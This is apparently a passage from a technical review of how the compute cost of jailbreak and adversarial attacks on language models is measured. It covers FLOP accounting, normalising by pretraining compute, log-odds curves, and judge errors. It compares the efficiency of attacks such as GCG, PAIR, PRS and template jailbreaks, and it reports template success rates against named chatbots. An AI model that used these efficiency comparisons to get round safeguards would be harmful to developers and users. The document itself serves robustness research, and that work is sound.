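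GCG's split could also change a little. If its totals also include a judge that uses a fixed amount of compute, the number of steps rose by somewhat more than a third.

A judge's computing operations count toward the attacker's total if the attacker uses the judge to decide when to stop. An attacker who reads the responses without a judge spends time instead, and a judge that researchers run only to grade the results adds nothing to the attacker's total.

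### Whether FLOP rankings hold in dollars

Ranking attacks by FLOPs gives the same order as ranking them by cost if a FLOP costs the same in every attack. It usually doesn't, so the ranking holds only if the ratio between the attacks' FLOPs is larger than the ratio between their prices per FLOP. In the HarmBench results, GCG used 2.4 times as many FLOPs as the templates against the half-billion-parameter model and 17.5 times as many against the 7-billion-parameter model. The templates would cost more than GCG if their FLOPs were more than 2.4 times as expensive as GCG's against the smaller model, or more than 17.5 times as expensive against the larger one.

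A difference of 2.4 times is quite plausible. GCG can test many trial inputs at once, which keeps a chip busy. A chatbot writes its response one token at a time, and the chip can spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that their FLOP counts may not reflect memory speed, delays or how well the work runs in parallel. The ranking on the larger model is more likely to hold, at least for an attacker who runs the model on rented chips. API prices may not follow FLOPs at all.

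*Fair ASR* raises a different objection, that two attacks can use the same number of FLOPs but send the target very different numbers of queries. The attack that sends more is more likely to hit a rate limit or get the attacker's account suspended. FLOPs are also usually unknown for closed models, because the developers do not publish enough information. *Fair ASR* therefore counts queries to the target and reports helper calls separately. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out text length, API prices and the work of writing templates by hand.

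Studies that measure effort in FLOPs can still rank attacks differently. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compared four types of attack by FLOPs and found that prompt-rewriting attacks tended to use compute more efficiently than optimization attacks. Similarly, PAIR, which rewrites prompts, leads GCG, which uses optimization, in *Risk Under Pressure*. But in tests by Boreiko and colleagues, GCG succeeded on an average of 28% of requests across ten models and PAIR on 13%. PRS, another optimization attack, succeeded on 89% and also used the fewest FLOPs.

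Some of the disagreement probably comes from the attack settings. Boreiko and colleagues let each attack run until it met its own stopping rule, which gives a slow attack like GCG more time than ten attempts do. They also gave PAIR a larger helper model, Mixtral 8x7B, which uses about twice as many FLOPs per token as a 7-billion-parameter helper, or nearly seven times as many if the count wrongly includes inactive parameters. PRS starts from text prepared in advance, and its FLOP total leaves out that preparation.

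### A zero-FLOP attack

Boreiko and colleagues give an extreme example of this problem. An attacker with a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks needs no computation to produce one, so the attack counts as zero FLOPs, even if people or computers put a great deal of effort into finding the entries. The templates in *Risk Under Pressure* have the same advantage, since their FLOP totals cover only trying them out.

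Boreiko and colleagues reply that ready-made templates have limited value because developers will probably patch newer models against them. Results in *Fair ASR* support this only in part. A set of eight templates published in 2024 still succeeded on 86% and 76% of requests to two open models that OpenAI released in 2025. The templates worked much less often against closed models, succeeding on 33% of requests to GPT-5 and 11% to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But developers can't patch copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. The reply also doesn't address the effort of finding a template, which is missing from the total however long the template stays useful.

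### Errors in the count

Software bugs can also make FLOP counts wrong. Howe and colleagues found a bug that sometimes undercounted the FLOPs of attacks when they evaluated a model across several GPUs, the chips that do the computing. It affected only the largest model, the 11.6-billion-parameter Pythia. If the software had recorded the work of only one GPU out of two, for example, the measured compute for attacking that model would have been half the true amount. An error like this is worse than a constant error across all models because it can distort how attack compute appears to change with model size.

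They corrected it by hand in the chart that plots attack success against attack compute for spam. A given number of attack iterations should take the same share of pretraining compute for every Pythia model, so they scaled up the largest model's figures until its share matched the others. This correction is sensible, but it means the largest model's attack compute in the chart is partly an assumption. The main balance plot leaves that model out.

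A separate bug shifted the curves for the two smallest models too far to the right in a chart of adversarial training with the RandomToken attack. The researchers did not correct the curves but explained the error in the caption. The chart shows accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the error does not affect the balance slopes. In a chart of attack compute against defense compute, the same shift would have made the smallest models appear to need more defense compute than they did.

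## Dividing effort by pretraining compute

Howe and colleagues measure effort on both axes of the balance plot as a pretraining share, which is FLOPs divided by the model's pretraining compute. Each attack iteration takes more FLOPs on a larger model, so they use this share to get an "apples-to-apples comparison" across model sizes of attacks with the same number of iterations.

### Why model size cancels

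Take a GCG attack of n iterations on an input of T tokens. By the standard rules, each iteration takes about 262NT FLOPs for a model with N parameters (6NT for the gradient and 2NT for each of the 128 trial inputs). Pretraining on M tokens takes 6NM, so

pretraining share = (n × 262NT) / (6NM) ≈ 44 × n × T / M.

The parameter count N is in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The ratio depends only on the number of iterations, the input length and the number of training tokens. All Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, so with a 500-token input each iteration takes about 7 × 10⁻⁸ of pretraining compute, whether the model has 7.6 million parameters or 11.6 billion.

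For Pythia, the attack axis is therefore the number of iterations expressed as a fraction of pretraining compute. Howe and colleagues report that an attack using a millionth of pretraining compute succeeded on half of the spam inputs before adversarial training and on less than a tenth after a little adversarial training. A millionth is about 14 iterations if the emails are 500 tokens long, and about 28 if they are 250.

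The defense axis works in nearly the same way, because almost all of a round's compute goes to searching for attacks on 200 examples. Each iteration in the round's schedule uses about 0.0015% of pretraining compute. The smallest model's first round, with 9 iterations per example, uses about 0.013%, and its full run of 60 rounds uses about 3.2%. The largest model's five rounds use about 0.3%.

For Pythia, Howe and colleagues could have plotted attack iterations against training iterations and produced almost the same graph. Their appendix includes charts of attack success against the raw number of iterations.

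### When larger models train on more text

The cancellation works only if every model was trained on the same amount of text, but developers often train larger models on more. Canale notes that the most compute-efficient recipe increases parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. In that case M grows in proportion to N, and the share for a fixed number of iterations falls as 1/N.

The table follows one attack, 100 iterations on a 500-token input, across three model sizes. The last column assumes 20 training tokens per parameter.

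| Model size | Attack compute, FLOPs | Share if every model trains on 300 billion tokens | Share at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.3 × 10^16 | 7.3 millionths | 109 millionths |
| 10 billion | 1.3 × 10^17 | 7.3 millionths | 10.9 millionths |
| 100 billion | 1.3 × 10^18 | 7.3 millionths | 1.1 millionths |

The same 100 iterations take ten times as many FLOPs with each step up in size. At each step, their share of pretraining compute stays the same in one column and falls to a tenth of its previous value in the other.

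Qwen2.5 is one case where this affects real charts. Its developers had not published token counts for each size, so Howe and colleagues estimated them from the published total of 18 trillion tokens. They assumed the same ratio between sizes as in the previous generation, Qwen2, whose smallest model was trained on 12 trillion tokens and whose larger ones were trained on 7 trillion. This gave 18 trillion for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 10.5 trillion for the rest.

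On these estimates, one attack iteration takes a 1.7 times larger share of pretraining compute on any of the larger models than on the smallest. The larger models would therefore look harder to attack even if attacks succeeded after the same number of iterations on every model, and Howe and colleagues found similar iteration counts across this family. If all sizes were in fact trained on 18 trillion tokens, that part of the gap would disappear.

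Comparing shares between families is even worse. An iteration on the smallest Qwen2.5 model takes about a sixtieth of the share of pretraining compute that it takes on a Pythia model. Two charts in the study, one for each family, are labeled as showing models after adversarial training with 0.001% of pretraining compute. With 500-token inputs, that would cover nearly three rounds on the smallest Qwen2.5 model but less than a tenth of a round on the smallest Pythia model. Howe and colleagues saved models only after complete rounds, so the label can hardly be exact for Pythia.

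Dividing by pretraining compute can also reverse a published result. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that attacking the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model took 20 times as many FLOPs as attacking the half-billion-parameter one with GCG, and 2.8 times as many with templates. Based on estimated token counts, the larger model's pretraining took about nine times as much compute. As a share of pretraining compute, GCG therefore takes a little over twice as much on the larger model, while templates take only about a third as much. A reader of the divided figures would conclude that size makes template attacks easier.

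### What the division does to the balance plot

The effect on the balance plot follows from the power law for attack and defense compute, A = k × D^b. Let P be the model's pretraining compute, and write a = A/P and d = D/P for the two shares. Substituting aP for A and dP for D gives aP = k × (dP)^b. Dividing by P and taking logarithms gives

log a = log k − (1 − b) × log P + b × log d.

The slope is still b. The gap between attack and defense also stays the same for each model, because dividing by pretraining compute subtracts the same log P from both. If an attack takes a thousandth as many FLOPs as the defense, it also takes a thousandth of the defense's share of pretraining compute.

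Division lowers the height of each curve by (1 − b) × log P, so curves for models with more pretraining compute drop further. With a slope of 0.6, the curve for a model with ten times the pretraining compute of another drops by an extra factor of about 2.5. With a slope of exactly 1, which is roughly what Gleave described in 2024, division doesn't change the heights. The slopes in the 2025 study are all below 1, so division affects how its curves for different model sizes line up.

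To see who gains as models grow, suppose the height k rises with model size as N^g, and pretraining compute rises as N^q. The exponent q is 1 if all models train on the same number of tokens, and 2 if tokens grow in proportion to size. When every defender spends the same share, the share an attacker needs changes with size as

N^(g − (1 − b) × q).

So in the divided plot, defense gains with model size only if g is greater than (1 − b) × q, whereas in the undivided plot, a larger model's curve lies higher whenever g is above zero. The next table uses b = 0.6 and g = 0.6 and sets the attack effort for the smallest model to 1.

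| Model size | Attack FLOPs, equal defense FLOPs | Attack share, equal defense share, same training tokens (q = 1) | Attack share, equal defense share, tokens proportional to size (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 billion | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.63 |
| 100 billion | 16 | 2.5 | 0.40 |

Both share columns use the same relationship between attack and defense FLOPs. A g of 0.6 is above the threshold of 0.4 when q = 1, so defense gains, but below the threshold of 0.8 when q = 2, so defense loses.

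There is a good argument for dividing when all models have the same training tokens. If size brought no extra resistance, every model would break after the same number of attack iterations, given equal numbers of training iterations. Attack and defense compute would then both be proportional to N, so g would equal 1 − b. On an undivided plot with a slope of 0.6, the larger models' curves would still lie higher because larger models take more computation to run. Dividing by pretraining compute would make the curves coincide. Any gap that remains between Pythia curves in the divided plot is therefore resistance beyond the extra computation of running a bigger model, apart from chance differences between pretraining runs.

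If training tokens grow in proportion to model size, dividing by pretraining compute overcorrects. The same imaginary models would appear easier to attack as they grow, even though they are equally resistant. Dividing by the FLOPs of a single forward pass avoids this because it gives a number of passes, regardless of how long the models trained.

This affects the projected advantage of defense. The larger Pythia models' curves tend to lie higher in the divided plot, so g seems to exceed 1 − b in the range tested. If training text grew with model size, g would have to exceed 2(1 − b) for larger models' curves to lie higher. The Pythia results can't show whether it would, because every Pythia model saw the same amount of text, and training on more could itself change how robust a model is.

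### One set of training runs in three units

Canale's reanalysis measures only the defender's side but shows how much the choice of unit matters. Canale publicly registered the analysis code and decision rule before looking at any outcomes, then applied them to the training records Howe and colleagues had released for eight Pythia sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The main analysis covers the spam task, with two training runs per size.

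For each run, Canale added up the defense compute, including the search for attacks, until a 128-iteration GCG attack succeeded on at most 10% of inputs. The next tested copy of the model also had to meet this target, and accuracy on ordinary inputs had to stay within two points of its starting value. Howe and colleagues had tested copies only every few rounds, so the compute needed to reach the target is known only to fall between the totals for two tested copies, and the fit uses those ranges. All 16 runs met the target.

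| Unit of defense effort | Growth with model size N | Effort for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | N^0.60 | 4.0 times as much |
| Share of pretraining compute | N^−0.40 | 0.40 times as much |
| Training examples | N^−0.42 | 0.38 times as much |

The 95% interval for the exponent in training examples is −0.52 to −0.31. Like the interval for FLOPs, it excludes zero, so the two trends go in opposite directions.

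For Pythia, the share of pretraining compute is nearly proportional to the number of examples, so the two fall at almost the same rate. The rates differ slightly because a larger model's schedule uses stronger attacks in its early rounds, so each example takes a little more search.

Canale reports that the share needed falls from about 0.3% for the smallest model to about 0.03% for the largest. With 500-token emails, that is roughly 14 rounds for the smallest model and one or two for the largest. Howe and colleagues' method can't train for less than a round, so the share can't fall much further. If even larger models also needed a single round, the compute for that round would rise in proportion to model size, and the share would stop falling.

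Canale labels a result "scaling helps" when defense compute grows more slowly than the budget available for it. That budget is pretraining compute, which grows as N^1 because all Pythia models saw the same text. If the budget grew as N^2 instead, the dividing line would move to an exponent of 2. An exponent of 0.60 would then look even better for the defender, because defense compute's share of the budget would fall as N^−1.4.

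Extra training text therefore makes the defender look better in a chart of defense alone, because the same defense becomes a smaller share of pretraining compute. In the balance plot, the attack's share shrinks by the same factor, but the extra text favors the attacker. To get back to the same share, the defender has to use more FLOPs, and with a slope below 1, attack compute rises less than in proportion, so the attack's share ends up lower than before.

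Canale's exponent also gives a rough estimate of g. A model meets the target when an attacker needs 128 iterations to reach 10% success, and the FLOPs in 128 iterations are proportional to N. Defense compute grows as N^0.60, so the power law gives g = 1 − 0.60 × b. For any slope b between 0 and 1, g is above 1 − b, so defense gains with size when all models train on the same text. When training tokens grow in proportion to size, defense gains only if b is above about 0.71. That threshold ranges from 0.63 to 0.82 over Canale's interval for the exponent. The estimate assumes that one slope applies to every size and that extra training text changes neither b nor g. There is little evidence for either assumption.

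### How well the exponent holds up

The other tasks give lower exponents than spam, so the share falls even faster in them.

| Task | Model sizes | Exponent in FLOPs | 95% interval | Exponent as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8 | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | −0.40 |
| Movie reviews | 7 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | −0.65 |
| Matching passwords | 8 | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | −0.60 |
| Word length | 7 | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | −0.51 |

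The smallest model is missing from two tasks because it got fewer than 90% of ordinary inputs right before adversarial training. For the verdicts, Canale used wider intervals to allow for eight analyses at once, and a task passed only if its whole interval was below 0.9. Word length narrowly failed because its interval reached 0.93, so it counts as undetermined. The other three tasks passed. None of the models trained against RandomToken instead of GCG met the target, so there was no exponent to estimate.

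For spam, the result holds under many changes to the analysis. A target of 5% success gives an exponent of 0.58, and a target of 20% gives 0.47. Testing with either 32 or 64 attack iterations instead of 128 gives 0.50. Leaving out one model size at a time gives values from 0.55 to 0.66, and using only one of the two runs per size gives 0.65 or 0.55. The lowest value, 0.45, comes from excluding the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers, from the parameter count. That table is a large part of the smallest models, so excluding it widens the range of model sizes and makes the fitted line less steep. In all of these versions, larger models need more FLOPs but a smaller share of pretraining compute. The FLOPs needed still typically differ from the fitted line by a factor of about 1.8, and two runs per size are too few to estimate that scatter precisely.

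The training schedule is a bigger worry because it changes with model size, and a small model may spend many rounds on weak attacks from which it learns little. Canale thinks this plausibly inflates the small models' FLOPs and makes the exponent too low. If every size used the same schedule, FLOPs might rise faster than N^0.60 and the share might fall more slowly than N^−0.40.

The four smallest models all had 60 rounds, so they can be compared under a single schedule. Their exponent is 0.25, which is lower than the overall figure, although correcting for the bias should have raised it. But the 95% interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, includes both no growth and growth faster than 0.60. It excludes 1, the exponent at which the share would stop falling with size. These models cover only a sixteenfold range in size, all at the small end, so they provide little evidence about the billion-parameter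 models, where the schedule differs most.

Canale's second study used one training recipe for every model size, though on a different problem. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with half a billion to 72 billion parameters to stop choosing risky answers to questions on topics such as seeking power or wealth. The training compute needed grew as N^0.48, while the number of examples needed fell as N^−0.52. The study had no attacker, so it can't confirm the robustness exponent, but it shows that effort measured in compute and effort measured in examples can trend in opposite directions without any change in schedule.

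### Whose budget grows with the training bill

The share of pretraining compute is a sensible unit for a developer who sets aside a fixed part of the training budget for robustness. If the developer allows 1%, the smallest and largest of the eight models are both well under the limit, at Canale's estimates of 0.3% and 0.03% respectively. The largest needs about 33 times as many FLOPs as the smallest, but its training budget is more than 300 times larger.

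Even for this developer, the published shares are too low to plan with because they leave out some of the work. In the Qwen2.5 experiments, Canale did not count testing as part of the effort, though it took 45 to 71% of the computing time for models of 3 billion parameters and up. The shares also exclude finding the failures to correct.

The case for dividing the attacker's effort is much weaker, since an attacker uses FLOPs, queries or time and doesn't bear the cost of training the target. With 10^18 FLOPs for one 500-token input, an attacker can run about 7,600 GCG iterations against a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, which equals 0.06% of the model's pretraining compute. Against a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, the same FLOPs allow about 76 iterations and equal less than 0.0001% of pretraining compute. The number of iterations falls by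 a factor of 100, but the share of pretraining compute falls by a factor of almost 700.

Holding the defender to a fixed share of pretraining compute and measuring the attacker in FLOPs would make more sense. Attack compute then grows with model size as N^(g + b × q). With b and g both at 0.6, a model ten times larger takes 16 times as many FLOPs to attack if all models train on the same text, and 63 times as many if tokens grow in proportion to size. In the second case, the attack share on the divided plot falls to 0.63 of its value for the smaller model.

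Both figures are correct. When tokens grow in proportion to model size, a tenfold larger model takes 100 times the pretraining compute. A defender who uses a fixed share of that compute therefore uses 100 times as much, while the attacker needs 63 times as much. The attacker gains relative to the defender but still needs far more compute than before. The 63-fold increase matters for whether attackers have enough compute to carry out the attack. The ratio of 0.63 matters for the question Howe and colleagues ask, which is whether attacks will eventually take more compute than defense.

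Attackers may well put more effort into larger models because those are more attractive targets, but that effort need not scale with pretraining compute. A spammer earns the same from a delivered email whether the filter took 10^19 or 10^22 FLOPs to pretrain.

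## Plotting attack success as a raw rate or as log-odds

Dividing by pretraining compute changes the horizontal axis of a chart of attack success against attack compute. Researchers also have to choose whether the vertical axis shows the success rate or its log-odds. A trend that is straight on one of these scales bends on the other.

### What log-odds are

An attack's odds of success are its success rate divided by its failure rate. At a 90% success rate, the odds are 9, because the attack succeeds nine times for every failure. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, here in base 10.

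| Success rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −3.00 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −2.00 |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | −1.69 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −0.95 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 2.00 |

The log-odds scale stretches both ends of the range, so a rise from 1% to 10% takes up about as much space as a rise from 50% to 92%. Rates of exactly 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds, so they cannot appear on the chart.

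Because log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, they also magnify chance differences there. If an attack breaks two inputs out of 500 instead of one, its log-odds rise about as much as if it had broken 334 instead of 250.

### What a straight line in log-odds implies

Howe and colleagues plot the log-odds of attack success against the logarithm of attack compute and fit a straight line for each model. Write p for the success rate, A for attack compute, s for the slope of the line and c for a constant that sets its height. The line is then

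log(p / (1 − p)) = s × log A + log c.

Undoing the logarithms gives p / (1 − p) = c × A^s, and solving for p gives

p = c × A^s / (1 + c × A^s).

When successes are rare, c × A^s is much smaller than 1, so p = c × A^s / (1 + c × A^s) ≈ c × A^s. When successes are common, c × A^s is much larger than 1, so the failure rate is 1 − p = 1 / (1 + c × A^s) ≈ 1 / (c × A^s).

A low success rate therefore grows as A^s, and a low failure rate shrinks as A^−s. With a slope of 1, doubling attack compute doubles a success rate of 0.1% and halves a failure rate of 0.1%. With a slope of 0.5, the attacker needs four times the compute for the same effect.

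The same exponent applies at both ends. This is a strong assumption, because an attack may break its first few inputs at a different speed from its last few.

### Straight lines on the raw scale and repeated attempts

If the raw success rate is a straight line against log compute, each doubling of compute adds the same number of percentage points. If extended far enough, the line rises above 100% at one end and falls below zero at the other, so it can only describe a middle range.

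A straight line can still fit raw success rates well over a limited range. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak other language models in more than 600 pairings. For each target, they fitted a straight line in log-odds against the gap between the attacker's and the target's scores on a general knowledge test. But when they averaged each attacker's raw success rate over all targets, the average rose almost linearly with the attacker's score. Both findings can hold because each target has an S-shaped curve that is steep in a different place, and the average of many such curves can be nearly straight.

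If attempts on an input are independent and each has the same chance of success, the chance that the input is still unbroken declines exponentially with the number of attempts, which is eventually faster than any power law. RandomToken's iterations are independent of each other, unlike those of GCG, which improves on its previous string.

### How easy and hard inputs combine

Even if each input follows an exponential curve, the average may not. The table shows two invented sets of 1,000 inputs under repeated independent attempts. In the first set, 900 inputs have a 1 in 10 chance of breaking on each attempt, 90 have a 1 in 100 chance, nine have a 1 in 1,000 chance and one has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The second set has 250 inputs at each of these four levels.

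| Attempts per input | Expected unbroken inputs, mostly easy set | Expected unbroken inputs, evenly mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 405 | 811 |
| 100 | 42 | 565 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 318 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 92 |
| 100,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Up to 10,000 attempts, the number of unbroken inputs in the first set falls about tenfold for every tenfold increase in attempts, which is a power law with an exponent of about 1. In the second set, each tenfold increase breaks roughly another 225 to 250 inputs, which is close to a straight line on the raw scale. Beyond 10,000 attempts, only the hardest inputs are left in either set, and the decline becomes exponential.

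Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when a power law appears. The number of inputs with a single-attempt success chance below a small value q must shrink in proportion to q^b as q approaches zero, and b is then the exponent of the power law. They checked this on jailbreak data for 159 harmful requests. Success on each request followed the exponential pattern, while the average over all requests followed a power law for most models. The exception was Llama 3 8B, an open chatbot from Meta, whose average failure rate fell faster than a power law. Every request succeeded against it within the attempts allowed, so there was no long tail of very hard requests.

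Part of their data came from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024), which had models try math and coding problems up to 10,000 times each. The paper described the share of problems solved after n attempts as exp(−a × n^−b), an exponentiated power law. When most problems are solved, the share still unsolved is close to a × n^−b. The formula fits most of the paper's curves but misses noticeably on some, such as Llama 3 8B on a set of formal mathematics problems.

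Researchers use curves like these to predict the results of attacks too large to run. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assumed that success chances follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The failure rate then falls as n^−α, where n is the number of attempts. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted success after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points over 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. A simpler method was off by 12.04 points. It reuses each request's observed success rate, so it assumes that a request that failed in all of the first 100 attempts will never succeed.

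*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the exponent is fixed. In attacks of up to 10,000 attempts on Qwen2.5 chatbots, the exponent rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. Biroli fitted a curve with a drifting exponent to the first 100 attempts and used it to predict the share of requests still unbroken after more attempts. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta curve on the two models. On the smaller model, however, the two curves were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, so the dispute mostly concerns very long attacks.

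Other researchers had reported that failure eventually becomes exponential. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test requests, as in the last row of the table above. The change came later in larger random subsets of the requests.

### Two measurements and four predictions

Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of inputs after 10 iterations and on 50% after 90. Several curves pass through both points.

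The calculation is simple in log-odds. The odds of success are 1/9 after 10 iterations and 1 after 90, so nine times the iterations give nine times the odds. The slope of log-odds against log iterations is therefore 1, and the odds after n iterations are n/90. A success rate of 99% means odds of 99, which takes 99 × 90, or about 8,900 iterations.

On the raw scale, the success rate rises by 40 percentage points for each ninefold increase in iterations. The line reaches 99% at about 1,300 iterations and 100% at about 1,400. Below 5.8 iterations, it gives a negative success rate.

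An exponential curve, which assumes a constant chance of success per iteration, does not fit both points, since one through the first would give 61% after 90 iterations. A Weibull curve adds one parameter, w, making the failure rate exp(−(n/L)^w), where L sets the time scale. The two points give w = 0.86. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) derives the same curve for the number of failures before a first success. In its model, people reuse parts of earlier attempts, so the number of new versions grows more slowly than the number of attempts. This model may suit GCG better than one with independent attempts, because GCG also keeps much of its string from one iteration to the next.

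| Curve through both points | Iterations for 2% success | Success after 810 iterations | Iterations for 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in log-odds | 1.8 | 90% | 8,900 |
| Straight line in the raw rate | 6.4 | 90% | 1,300 |
| Weibull | 1.5 | 99% | 820 |
| Exponentiated power law | 3.8 | 81% | 209,000 |

All four curves fit both measurements, but their predictions differ by a factor of about 250 for 99% success and about four for 2%. Howe and colleagues avoid most of this problem in the balance plot by interpolating between measured iterations.

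Mixing easy and hard inputs can also produce the log-odds line in this example. In Feng and colleagues' formula, setting α to 1 and β to 90 gives a failure rate of 90/(90 + n) after n attempts, which is the same curve. With other values of α, the beta curve is not straight in log-odds. If most inputs are hard, success at first grows in proportion to n, while failure later falls as n^−α, so the two ends of the curve have different exponents.

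### Whether larger models have a smaller slope

Howe and colleagues report that the log-odds of attack success often rise more slowly with attack compute for larger models. This comparison of slopes depends on the vertical scale.

The next table shows two invented models. The small one is from the example above. An attack on the large one needs nine times as many iterations to reach any given success rate.

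| Iterations | Success against small model | Success against large model | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.2% | 8.8 | 0.95 |
| 90 | 50% | 10% | 40 | 0.95 |
| 810 | 90% | 50% | 40 | 0.95 |
| 7,290 | 98.8% | 90% | 8.8 | 0.95 |

The two lines are parallel in log-odds. They move apart on the raw scale between 10 and 90 iterations and come together between 810 and 7,290. A researcher who plotted raw rates only up to 90 iterations would conclude that attacks on the large model improve more slowly with compute, while one who started at 810 would conclude that they improve faster.

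The problem remains with log-odds if the true curve is not straight on that scale. Suppose both models follow the Weibull curve instead, again with a ninefold delay for the large one. Between 90 and 810 iterations, the average log-odds slope is 2.1 for the small model and 1.0 for the large one. The two curves have the same shape, but the large model is still on an earlier, flatter part of its curve. Slopes are safer to compare over the same range of success rates than over the same range of compute.

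Researchers can also compare curves horizontally, by measuring how many times as much compute the large model takes to reach a given success rate. Here it takes nine times as much at every rate, on both scales. Brown and colleagues found a similar pattern in problem solving, where models from one family had S-shaped curves with similar slopes at different horizontal positions. Dividing by pretraining compute changes these horizontal distances but not the slope of a log-odds line.

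The slopes that Howe and colleagues measured, for models without adversarial training, fell with model size in most cases, but there were several exceptions.

| Attack and model family | Slope falls with size | Little effect of size | Slope rises with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on Pythia | Spam, movie reviews, helpfulness, harmlessness | Matching passwords, word length | |
| RandomToken on Pythia | Spam, movie reviews, helpfulness, harmlessness, matching passwords | | Word length |
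| BEAST on Pythia | Harmlessness | | Spam |
| GCG on Qwen2.5 | Spam, harmlessness | | |
| BEAST on Qwen2.5 | Harmlessness | | Spam |

In both families, the slope for spam falls with model size under GCG but rises under BEAST, so the pattern depends on the attack as well as the model.

One of the 13 favorable cases is also doubtful. For GCG on Qwen2.5 in the harmlessness task, Howe and colleagues judge from the curves that larger models do better, but the trend line through the fitted slopes rises with model size. They warn that "the fits can be deceiving". The line is fitted to only a few slopes, one per model size, so one badly fitted slope could tilt it.

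### Judge errors at low success rates

Judges' mistakes also distort the curves in jailbreak studies. Nguyen and colleagues give the standard formula for their effect:

measured rate = d × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

d is the share of real successes that the judge detects, and f is its false-positive rate, the share of failures that it counts as successes. If f is 2.3%, the measured rate cannot fall below 2.3% on average, even if the attack never works, so a 2% success target could not be measured without a correction. The table assumes that the judge detects every real success.

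| True success rate | Measured rate | True log-odds | Measured log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% | none | −1.63 |
| 0.1% | 2.4% | −3.00 | −1.61 |
| 1% | 3.3% | −2.00 | −1.47 |
| 10% | 12.1% | −0.95 | −0.86 |
| 50% | 51.2% | 0 | 0.02 |

When the true rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the true log-odds rise by 1.00 but the measured log-odds rise by only 0.14, so the slope in this range looks about a seventh as steep as it is. The raw rate is distorted much less, with a real increase of 0.90 percentage points measured as 0.88. Low success rates are most common against robust models, so if larger models are more robust, false positives alone could make their log-odds slopes look smaller.

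Missed successes also limit the measured rate at the high end. If a judge misses 5% of successful attacks and makes no other errors, the measured rate levels off at 95%.

Repeated attempts make false positives a bigger problem, because one is enough for a request to count as broken. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a false-positive rate of 1% per response produces an apparent success rate of 39.5% after 50 independent attempts, and a rate of 2.3% produces 69%.

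Real judges can be this inaccurate. Biroli had two judges score the same responses, and the first flagged 4.4% as harmful while the second flagged 0.3%. When people checked responses from one model, only 14% of the first judge's flags were correct, compared with 79% of the second's. If the 14% figure holds for all the responses, the first judge wrongly flagged about 3.8% of them, and much of its success curve would reflect those errors. Biroli's curve also predicted results well under the stricter second judge, which is better evidence that the curve's shape is real.

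A researcher who knows both error rates can correct the measured rate by subtracting f and dividing by d − f. The correction is imprecise when the measured rate is close to f. With 500 inputs, a measured rate of about 2.4% has a standard error of 0.7 points, so it is hard to tell from the corrected figure whether the true rate is 0.1% or 1%.

### Choosing a scale and testing the fit

The raw rate suits questions about how many attacks get through. If an email provider receives a million attacked messages, 10,000 more get through when the success rate rises from 1% to 2%, and the same is true when it rises from 50% to 51%. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the raw rate against FLOPs, which is reasonable because they ask how much risk an attacker adds with a given amount of compute.

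When successful attacks are rare but very damaging, a rise in the success rate from 0.01% to 0.1% matters a great deal. A raw chart would hide this rise, but log-odds or the logarithm of the success rate show it clearly. For measuring how long the most resistant inputs withstand attack, the logarithm of the attack's failure rate is the simplest choice. Plotted against log compute, a power-law decline in the failure rate is a straight line, and an exponential decline bends downward.

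The best test of a curve is to fit it to short attacks and see how well it predicts longer ones, as both Biroli and Feng and colleagues did. The longer attacks must have lengths at which the candidate curves give different predictions. In the worked example, the log-odds line and the raw line both give 90% success after 810 iterations, so a test at that length could not distinguish them. After 1,400 iterations, the raw line gives 100% and the log-odds line 94%, so with 500 inputs the raw line predicts that none will remain unbroken and the log-odds line predicts 30.

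A log-odds line has the same slope at low and high success rates, so a researcher can also fit the slope separately in each range and compare. If the slopes differ, results for individual inputs help to explain why. If the shape comes from mixing easy and hard inputs, the inputs that take longest to attack successfully in one run should also take longest when the researcher repeats the attack with a different random start. If the order changes completely from run to run, differences in difficulty probably don't explain the shape, and a curve that assumes attempts build on one another may be a better choice.

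## Fixed attack budgets and targets that are never reached

Measuring how the success rate changes with attack length requires running attacks of many lengths, so most evaluations stop after a fixed number of iterations or queries and report the success rate there. The choice of limit can decide which of two models looks harder to attack. If no attack on a model succeeds within the limit, the evaluation shows only that breaking the model takes more effort than the limit allowed.

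### Equal iterations and equal compute

An attack iteration on a model ten times larger takes about ten times as many FLOPs, so an attacker with a fixed amount of compute can run only about a tenth as many. A study that limits the number of iterations instead counts each one as the same amount of effort on every model.

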